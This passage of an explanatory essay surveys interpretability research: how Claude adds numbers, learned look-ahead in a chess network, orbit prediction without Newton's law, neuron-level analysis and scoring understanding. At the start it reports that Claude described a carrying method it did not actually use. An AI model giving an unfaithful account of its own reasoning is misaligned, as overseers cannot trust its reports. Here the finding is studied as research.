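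When the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The activations showed the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. The experiment goes further than a faithfulness test with a planted hint because it compares the model's explanation with the computation itself.

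Claude also used the memorised fact outside arithmetic questions. The same pattern became active when it predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Leela's network could have learned to look ahead inside its layers, even without a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on Lichess puzzles in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

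The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had one winning move. They discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the stronger network got right. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 before it picks the knight move.

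For each puzzle, a program made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the stronger network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. The researchers then ran the stronger network on the original puzzle but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that Jenner's team had adapted the network to take only the current position as input, because altering a whole game history would have been harder.

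In the tenth layer, replacing the square where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important of the other squares, the equivalent fall was from 50 to about 37 per cent. This comparison leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which should matter in any case. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single link between the two moves' landing squares to zero was enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less.

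A probe could also predict the player's next move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network considers at least one future line of play in these puzzles. It doesn't show how often the network does so in ordinary games, because the researchers picked positions that seemed to need it. It also doesn't show that the network compares many lines, as Stockfish does.

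Later work on the same network shows that a good method doesn't guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have made at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles it got wrong, the move read from an earlier layer was the winning one. Jenner's tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. About 87 per cent of them required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken that tendency, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. A tester who gave full credit for the look-ahead would have overestimated how well the network plays.

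### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions without the underlying model that people expect. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of orbits to test whether it would learn anything like Newton's law.

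Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the positions of planets in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The network's predictions fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. None of the formulas made physical sense, and three left out distance. The predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities matched Newton's law every time.

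In this test, Vafa and colleagues judged what the network had learned by how it handled a new task after a little more training, not by looking inside it. They preferred this to a probe because several descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network uses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest that a network like this may have a sensible method that the tester wasn't looking for. Vafa's network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each network could see. They then used probes to look for both kinds of physics. A perfect reading would score 1:

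| Positions the network could see | Measurements of the ellipse | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| Last 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the longer view seemed to use a method like Kepler's, and it predicted orbits more accurately. The network with the shorter view seemed to use a method like Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that this second network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

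Their evidence comes only from probes. In their simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, so a network might represent the force without using it to predict the next position. A better test would be to change the force pattern and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. They also used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues, so their results don't show that the original network was fitting ellipses.

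### What single neurons do

Until recently, most researchers didn't try to read large language models one *neuron* at a time. Neurons are small units that make up part of each layer, and many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the first, and studied that instead. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* describes this method. Lindsey and colleagues used it to find the two paths a model used to add 36 and 59. The substitute is imperfect, so they checked important findings by intervening in the original model.

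Work from 2026 suggests that the substitute may often be unnecessary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that explanations using a model's own neurons can be as compact as those from a widely used kind of substitute. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons are understandable and that researchers had misread the early examples. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activity is counted separately, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

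*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) explains how a neuron can seem to mix unrelated concepts more than it does. One neuron in an open model is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the output. Judged by what it adds to the output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

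Even if every neuron had a clear label, someone would still have to work out how thousands of them produce one answer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a single model needs at each step. When the model used only the most active 320 of every 4,096, its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number grows about twentyfold.

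### Could a tester turn this into a score?

A wrong explanation can still score highly if it is judged by the share of a network's behaviour it accounts for. When researchers isolate one of the pizza network's circles, the clock formula accounts for about 75 per cent of the variation in the network's output, while the pizza formula accounts for 99 per cent. With only the clock formula, they might have concluded that the network adds angles and that their explanation was good but incomplete.

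For larger models, explanations are rarely that complete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are their successes, and even those explanations captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The model may well work differently on the prompts that researchers can't explain, and an average over the explained ones would miss this. The same problem arises with small networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged numbers in circles, and the share was 12 per cent or less for deeper ones.

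Labour is becoming less of an obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues had to group patterns by hand for each prompt, while Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons. Access to weights is still a problem. The neuron studies used open models, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the results apply to models with undisclosed designs. Outsiders must rely on the developer's account for models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

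Even with full access to a network's workings, testers have no agreed scale that runs from looking up answers to using a general method. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it relies partly on having memorised the sum of 6 and 9. Most adults have memorised that sum too, and Claude can also use it to work out the year a journal was published. A tester could reasonably place Claude's method near either end of the scale. It is no easier to rank the clock algorithm above the pizza algorithm, or Newton's method of predicting orbits above Kepler's when the Kepler-like network predicts them better.

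Researchers can build a scale of this kind when they understand the whole task. Nanda and colleagues measured how well their network did at each stage of training with only the five circles, and how well it did without them. They could then track the network as it memorised answers, built the clock method and finally discarded most of what it had memorised. This required knowing exactly which components belonged to the clock method, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model.

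Vafa and colleagues offer two scores that don't require a complete explanation of how a network works. They trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them a little more on new questions about the board. The first score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer when different games lead to the same board, and the second measures how often it gives different answers when the boards differ. A perfect score is 1 on each. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same design scored 0.71 and 0.84 without the training on Othello moves, so learning to predict moves had made it worse at telling boards apart. The trained network tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same legal moves, which was the only information about the board that its original training required.

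Among the five types of network compared, those with better scores also did better on new tasks, such as working out which colour had more pieces on the board. This is some evidence that the score predicts performance beyond the original task. The tester still has to decide in advance which model of the world the network should have, which is much easier for Othello than for most tasks people give language models.
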